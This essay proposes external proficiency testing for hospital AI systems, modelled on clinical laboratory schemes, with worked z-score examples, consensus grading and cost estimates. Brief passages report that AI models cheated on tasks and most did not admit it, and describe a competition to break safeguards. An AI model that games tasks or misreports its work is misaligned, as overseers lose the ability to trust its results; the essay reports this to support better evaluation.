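The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical AI seek advance approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. Afdideh and colleagues describe the agency's August 2025 guidance on these plans. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

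Such a plan covers changes the manufacturer foresees. If a device relies on another company's hosted model, the serving stack may change without the manufacturer's knowledge, so the manufacturer would still need routine controls. The FDA's reporting system is unlikely to substitute for these controls. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports about 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which judged the system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. Manufacturers report adverse events such as injuries, and a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one.

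The European Union already requires manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale. Its AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including many used in medicine, hiring and education. Providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and tell the provider about risks. These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

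According to the Royal College of Radiologists, manufacturers in Britain must run a surveillance system in proportion to the device's risk. Since October 2024, healthcare providers have also had to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. Most ordinary chatbots fall outside all these medical rules, so their monitoring depends largely on contracts and on what companies choose to do.

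### Do the checks become a ritual?

Once checks are routine, staff may run the control just because the schedule requires it, and repeat a failed control until it passes. Good figures on how often laboratories do this are hard to find, but frequent false alarms encourage it, and many laboratories use a rule that produces them. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* reports that about 59% of laboratories worldwide apply the 1-2s rule to every test, however precise the test is. With two controls per run, this rule rejects about 9% of good runs.

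Staff then have a reason to ignore alarms. If one run in 200 has a real fault and the rule catches 90% of faults, only about one alarm in 20 is real, so a technician who assumes that every alarm is false will be right about 95% of the time. Albert reports that doctors at Emory University largely ignored an AI tool that warned of bleeding in the brain because it raised so many alerts about patients already in hospital, most of whom had probably just had surgery and were expected to have blood there.

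These examples are a good argument against sensitive rules that raise constant false alarms, but a weaker one against routine checks. With two controls and limits set at three standard deviations, the false rejection rate falls to about 0.5%. Even if the rule catches only 73% of faults, two alarms in five are real, so staff have good reason to investigate each one.

Better limits don't guarantee that anyone will act, so a team should record every repeat and count how many alarms led to a known cause. It could also test the response every few months by sending the morning's control items to a deliberately degraded copy of the system, without telling the people on duty, and timing how long they take to stop using it.

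## External proficiency testing

A control chart can't reveal an error that was already present when the team took the baseline. If a laboratory's instrument reads 12 too high from its first day, a control sample with a true value of 250 averages 262, the laboratory centres its chart there, and every later reading looks normal. A poor system prompt can go unnoticed in the same way. If a hospital's AI system passes 69 of 100 items every morning, its chart stays flat, and the hospital doesn't learn that others get 82 from the same model.

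External proficiency testing provides the missing comparison. It can't replace the daily check, because its rounds are months apart. If a scheme tests on one day every four months, a fault that lasts four days, like the brevity instruction in Claude Code, has about a 3% chance of being present on that day.

### How a scheme works

The organiser prepares a batch of material, checks that every vial contains the same thing and sends samples to all the participating laboratories, which don't know the values. Each laboratory measures them as it would measure patients' samples and reports its results by a deadline. New York State's Wadsworth Center also requires laboratories to rotate the samples among the staff who do the test, and forbids laboratories to discuss results with each other before the deadline. Under the federal rule on taking part, as copied in FindLaw's *Condition*, the analyst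 and the laboratory director must sign a statement that they gave the samples no special handling.

The organiser then needs an assigned value, the figure that counts as correct. Ideally it comes from a reference method of proven accuracy, but Plebani estimates that reference methods and materials exist for only 25 to 30 of the substances that laboratories measure. For the others, schemes usually use the consensus of the participants. Consensus is a weaker standard, because if most laboratories use a method that reads 5% too high, an accurate laboratory will seem to read too low.

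Plebani describes a ranking of proficiency testing schemes into six categories. The top two use commutable samples with reference values, and the best also checks whether a laboratory gets the same result twice. The middle two use commutable samples without reference values, and the bottom two have neither. A scheme for AI systems could reach the top category by using real questions with independently established answers and sending some of them twice.

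The usual score is

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* the assigned value and σ the scheme's standard deviation. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more calls for action. If *X* is 250 and σ is 8, a laboratory that reports 262 has a *z* of 1.5 and passes.

The organiser can calculate σ from the spread of the participants' results or base it on the error that doctors can tolerate. If it uses the spread, the limits widen when everyone is imprecise, and poor results pass. With a tolerable error, somebody has to decide what is tolerable, and the answer may differ between schemes. Plebani mentions that a laboratory's performance on the same substance can be acceptable in one scheme and unacceptable in another.

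Schemes often compare a laboratory with its peer group, the laboratories that use the same method. This is fairer when the material reacts differently in different instruments. Giannoli and colleagues list peer-group results among the ways a laboratory can check whether its results are too high or too low. But a fault in every instrument of one make shifts the whole group's results, so all its members still pass.

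### The American rules

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) of 1988 require proficiency testing for American laboratories that perform tests of moderate or high complexity. Laboratories that do only simple tests can hold a certificate of waiver, which exempts them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories* (1992) requires the others to enrol in an approved scheme for each specialty in which they want certification. The numbers of samples and events below come from the bacteriology rules in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, the current online text. The chemistry rules use the same numbers.

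| | US rule for laboratories | Possible rule for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per event | At least five | 100 or more items, since text costs little to send |
| Events per year | At least three, roughly evenly spaced | Three, plus one after a change of model |
| Pass mark | 80% for most tests, 100% for ABO blood typing | A minimum score set in advance, higher where errors are dangerous |
| Repeated failure | Failing the same test in two events running, or in two of three, can bring compulsory training, penalties or loss of the right to perform it | The hospital stops using the system for that task until it passes two rounds |
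| Outside help | A laboratory that deliberately sends a sample to another laboratory can lose its certificate for at least a year | Staff may not send items to an expert or to a model outside the product |

American schemes mostly judge chemistry results against fixed limits instead of *z*-scores. A glucose result, for example, must be within 8% of the target, or within 6 milligrams per decilitre if that is wider.

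Five samples are too few to detect poor performance reliably. A laboratory that gets 20% of its samples wrong will score below the 80% mark in only about 26% of testing events, and has about a 17% chance of failing at least two of the three events in a year. An AI scheme can use many more items, so it should work better than the laboratory scheme in this respect.

Some other rules would need to change. The Wadsworth Center does not let laboratories send out proficiency samples, even if they routinely send patients' samples elsewhere for confirmation. An AI product may automatically pass some requests to a second model, as Claude Fable 5 does, and users then get the second model's answers. The scheme should therefore allow automatic switching and record when it happens.

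CLIA requires proficiency testing only for a laboratory's primary method, so a similar AI rule would leave a hospital's fallback model untested. According to CMS, the federal agency that administers CLIA, a laboratory with several sites under one certificate needs only one enrolment. Requiring a separate enrolment for each version of the scaffolding would be safer for AI, because a hospital group with five different system prompts has five deployed systems.

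### Ten hospitals with the same model

Suppose ten hospitals use the same pinned model to answer questions about patients' records, each with its own system prompt, retrieval and tools. An organiser writes 100 new questions about invented records and has experts agree on the correct answers. The hospitals load the records one morning, enter each question once through the screen that doctors use, and return their system's answers by evening. The organiser grades every hospital's answers with the same grader.

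The scores, in order, are 69, 78, 79, 80, 82, 82, 84, 85, 86 and 88. The median is 82. The middle half of the scores spans 5.5 points, and multiplying this by 0.741, the right factor for a normal distribution, gives a robust standard deviation of about 4. The lowest hospital therefore has

$$z = \frac{69 - 82}{4} = -3.25$$

which calls for action. The next lowest, at 78, has a *z* of −1 and passes.

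The organiser's use of the median and the robust standard deviation matters because a hospital's own bad result lowers the ordinary mean and widens the ordinary standard deviation. For these scores, the ordinary values are 81.3 and 5.4, which would give the lowest hospital a *z* of only −2.3. With *n* participants, no *z* calculated this way can exceed (*n* − 1)/√*n* in magnitude. For ten hospitals this maximum is 2.85, so no hospital could reach the action limit, however bad its system was.

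Ten is still a small number. The median has a standard error of about 1.25σ/√*n*, here 1.6 points, and the usual correction adds this uncertainty to the denominator:

$$z' = \frac{69 - 82}{\sqrt{4^2 + 1.6^2}} \approx -3.0$$

The robust standard deviation could also easily be wrong by a third. Because the hospital's result is near the action limit, this leaves some doubt about which side it is on. With at least 18 participants, the correction for the median is small enough to ignore.

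Chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap if the hospital's score on 100 items varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier canary evaluation. The items' difficulty can't explain it either, because every hospital answers the same items. The cause is probably the hospital's scaffolding, its connection to the model or the way its staff entered the items.

The hospital can start with the items that it failed and most others passed. If nearly all of them depend on long records, its retrieval or context handling is the likely cause. Because the hospitals share a model, it can also rerun the items with the system prompt of a hospital near the median, which is easier than exchanging components between laboratories. If the score rises to about 80, the original prompt was the problem.

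### Which sites score low

The pattern of low scores helps to locate a fault:

| Low scores | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| At one hospital | Its scaffolding, or a mistake in the way it ran the test | Exchange components with a better hospital |
| At all hospitals that reach the model through one provider | That provider's serving stack | Send the same items to each provider without any scaffolding |
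| At all hospitals | Harder items, a wrong answer key, or a change in the model or its serving stack everywhere | Run items from earlier rounds and a reference model |

Here a provider is the company whose servers run the model, which may be the model's developer or a cloud company. Suppose that in the next round, the four hospitals on one cloud score 73, 75, 75 and 77, and the other six score 80, 82, 83, 84, 84 and 85. The median is 81. If σ is still 4, the lowest *z* is −2, so no hospital reaches the action limit. But if the provider made no difference, these four hospitals would take the bottom four places in only one round in 210 on average. An organiser who looked only at individual scores would miss this pattern, and grading each hospital only against others on the same cloud would remove it from the results. Reports should therefore show each hospital's score against all the participants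 as well as against its peers.

This comparison detects only large faults. With σ at 4 points, the difference between the average of four hospitals and the average of six has a standard error of 2.6 points. The misrouting of Claude requests in 2025 would have produced this kind of pattern, because it affected Anthropic's own servers far more than Amazon's or Google's. But by the earlier estimate, the gap would have been only 1.6 points even in the worst hour.

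If every hospital's score falls by 8 points, the median falls too, so all the *z*-scores look normal. The fall in the median isn't conclusive evidence of worse performance, because each round uses new items. At a pass rate of about 82%, chance differences in the difficulty of the 100 items can move the median between rounds with a standard deviation of roughly 4.6 points, so a fall of 8 points is only 1.7 standard deviations.

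To help explain a drop in the hospitals' scores, the organiser can hide some unpublished items from earlier rounds among the new ones. It can also keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own computer as a reference, with the same software and settings in every round, and test it on the items the hospitals receive. If the reference model's score drops by about as much as the hospitals' scores, the items are probably harder or the answer key contains mistakes. If the reference model does as well as before, the hospitals' model or its serving stack has probably changed.

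### What exists already

Existing outside checks mostly compare different models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's staff write the test items, keep them private so that they stay out of training data, and run them on new releases. In the tracker's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Such figures help a hospital decide which model to buy, but they don't show whether the hospital's own installation works or whether a model has changed since its release. MarginLab's daily tracker follows a complete product over time, but it covers only one product and tests it through MarginLab's own installation.

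Gray Swan's public competitions are a little closer to a proficiency round. In November 2026 participants spent 12 days trying to break the safeguards of 24 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. However, attackers choose their own methods, so the test items differ between models, and a later round may attract more skilful attackers.

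Government institutes also give several models the same tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. For its later *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and warned that the results don't reflect public deployment. That is sensible for finding out what a model could do if misused, but a proficiency test has to test the product as users get it.

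National institutes have also tested models jointly. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and later exercises included more countries, other languages and agents. In these exercises several testers examine one model, which reverses the usual arrangement. The results can show how much a score depends on the tester, but they don't compare hospitals or companies that use the model. Anyone running an AI scheme would need to know how much scores depend on the tester before trusting the scheme's own grading.

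The nearest equivalent outside medicine is comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Gao and colleagues' audit, described earlier, found that 11 of 31 endpoints gave answers detectably different from those of the published weights. The developer Moonshot has run a similar comparison for its Kimi K2 model, using its own service as the reference. These tests give many sites identical items and compare their answers with an assigned standard. But they cover only the serving stack, and the hosts have no duty to take part or to correct anything.

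Britain has long tested the people who read breast-screening images with PERFORMS, a set of cases with known diagnoses. In 2023 researchers in Nottingham gave 120 of these cases to a commercial algorithm, which did about as well as the average of 552 human readers. They tested one copy of the software once, so the study couldn't reveal differences between hospitals that had installed it. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects results from many hospitals and compares AI output with radiologists' reports. But each hospital contributes its own patients, so low agreement may reflect difficult cases or unusual radiologists. Sending the same 100 scans with known diagnoses to every hospital would rule out both explanations.

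Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the auditors are to monitor "model safety", and that the companies will also announce how they plan to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. If each company hires a different auditor with different methods, the results won't be comparable.

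An auditor is more like an inspector who visits a laboratory and reads its records than an organiser who posts it samples. An inspector can find a risky procedure before it causes an error, while samples show whether the procedures produce correct results. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) proposes a thorough form of inspection, in which independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees, work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It focuses on the risks of AI that developers use internally. Evaluators with this access could in principle also check things that a proficiency round can't, such as whether test items and customers' requests reach the same servers.

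### Questions without one right answer

Clinical summaries are harder to grade than blood glucose measurements because two good doctors may summarise the same record differently. Bacteriology offers a partial solution, which is to grade by consensus. Under the rules in eCFR, a response is correct if at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or at least 80% of all participants, agree on it. The organiser must try both methods before leaving a sample ungraded.

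The organiser of a proficiency test for AI systems could ask ten experts to answer each item before the round and keep only the items on which at least eight agree. If each expert has an 85% chance of giving the most common answer, an item is kept about 82% of the time. If the chance is 70%, it is kept only about 38% of the time. The rule removes many disputed items, which is fair to the participants but makes the test easier than real work.

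For longer answers, the experts can agree on which facts an answer must include and which mistakes it must avoid. The bacteriology rules also discourage guessing. A laboratory that reports the right organism together with a wrong one gets 1/(1 + 1), or half the marks. Under the same rule, an AI system couldn't improve its score by listing every possible diagnosis.

Some disagreement will remain about tone, emphasis and how cautious an answer should be. A scheme can report these differences separately, without a pass mark. If nine hospitals' systems send 5 to 10% of patients with a described symptom to the emergency department and the tenth hospital's system sends 40%, the tenth hospital should know that, even if nobody can say exactly what the right figure is.

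### When everyone makes the same mistake

Grading by consensus is more dangerous in AI than in bacteriology because many participants may use the same model. Suppose eight of ten hospitals use a model that recommends an outdated dose, and the other two use one that recommends the current dose. Under the 80% rule for participants, the outdated dose counts as the correct answer, and the two hospitals that gave the current dose are marked wrong.

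The organiser should therefore take its answer key from experts, reference texts or confirmed outcomes, and never from the participants' systems. Biopsy results, for instance, can settle whether a scan showed cancer. The ten-hospital example follows this rule because its median is calculated from marks awarded against an independent key.

A *z*-score shows only how a hospital compares with the others. A score of 82 may be typical and still too low for safe use, so the scheme also needs a minimum score that doesn't depend on the participants. When nearly all the systems fail an item, the scheme should check the answer key and, if it is correct, publish the item. If all ten systems overlook the same drug interaction, doctors at every hospital need to know, even though no hospital has an unusual score.

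Including several models and some clinicians would expose more shared errors. Different models may still make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar texts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately.

### Keeping the items secret

As described earlier, test items can leak through training, stored memory and document search. A testing scheme exposes them at many hospitals at once, so after one round the organiser has to assume they are no longer secret.

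The organiser can limit the damage by writing new items for each round and giving all the hospitals the same short testing window. Repeating a few items to link the rounds carries some risk, and the organiser should drop those items if systems improve much more on them than on the new ones.

Cheating is harder to spot in a scheme for AI systems than in one for laboratories. If two laboratories report the same strange error, the organiser may suspect that one copied the other, but two hospitals that use the same model will often report the same strange error without copying. The organiser could instead ask for the product's time-stamped logs and check that each answer came from the normal system at the first attempt.

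### Who pays

Laboratories normally pay a fee to take part in a scheme. For AI, the largest cost would probably be experts' time. Three rounds a year need 300 new items. If ten experts each spend ten minutes on every item at $150 an hour, the answer key costs $75,000. Having people check a tenth of the grading for ten hospitals, at five minutes an answer, adds about $4,000, so each hospital's share is about $7,900 a year. With 100 hospitals, the checking costs ten times as much but the answer key costs the same, so the share falls to about $1,100. These figures leave out administration and writing the items, but they show why a national scheme would be much cheaper per hospital than a local one.

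Who pays for the testing can affect the results. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both evaluators' independence and the state of their science. If hospitals pay the fees instead, the scheme doesn't depend on developers, but competition for hospitals gives the people running it a reason to make it easy to pass. American laboratories can't simply choose the easiest scheme, because the government approves only schemes that meet common rules on content and grading.

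Compulsory participation would help too. If joining is voluntary, the hospitals that most need the comparison may not join, and the median would then overstate how well AI systems perform. A public body could cover the fees of small hospitals, or insurers could make participation a condition of paying for an AI tool. Since the results would reveal faults in developers' serving stacks, developers could reasonably contribute to a common fund, as long as they had no say in the items or the grading.
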